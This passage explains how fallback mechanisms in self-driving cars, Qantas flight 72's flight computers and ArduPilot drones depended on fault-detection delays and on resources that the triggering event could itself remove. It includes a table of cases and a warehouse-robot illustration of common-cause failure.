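Uber, Airbus and ArduPilot all used a wait of about one second to tell real problems from brief disturbances. That wait used up most of the distance the Uber car had left before the collision. A drone at 10 m/s covers 10 m in that time, which may not matter in open sky. On flight 72, the spikes were too short for the one-second rule to reject the faulty unit. Engineers have to check each machine's waiting time against the room available and the pattern of likely faults.

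Uber and Waymo handled false alarms differently. Uber delayed its response to reduce them, which left no room to brake. Waymo accepted frequent requests for confirmation because staff could usually answer them quickly. This worked until many requests arrived at once, so the acceptable alarm rate depended on staff capacity as well as on the cars.

Each fallback also relied on something that could be missing when the machine needed it:

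| Case | Fallback | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | The operator takes over | A person watching the road |
| Cruise, 2023 | The car pulls over | Knowing where the pedestrian was |
| Waymo, December 2025 | The car waits for confirmation | Remote staff with time to answer |
| Waymo, July 2026 | The car stands still | A charged battery |
| Qantas flight 72 | The computers push the nose down | A correct angle of attack |
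| ArduPilot | The drone lands | Safe ground below |

In several of these cases, the event that triggered the fallback also removed something the fallback relied on. The collision hid the pedestrian from the Cruise car's lidar, and the blackout overloaded Waymo's staff. Before deployment, engineers can list what each fallback needs and check whether the event that triggers it could also remove any of those things. For example, a power cut in a warehouse could trigger the robots' camera alarm by darkening the aisles, and also shut down the wireless network that staff use to reset the robots. The robots could still brake safely, but they would then stay in the aisles, perhaps in front of the emergency exits.
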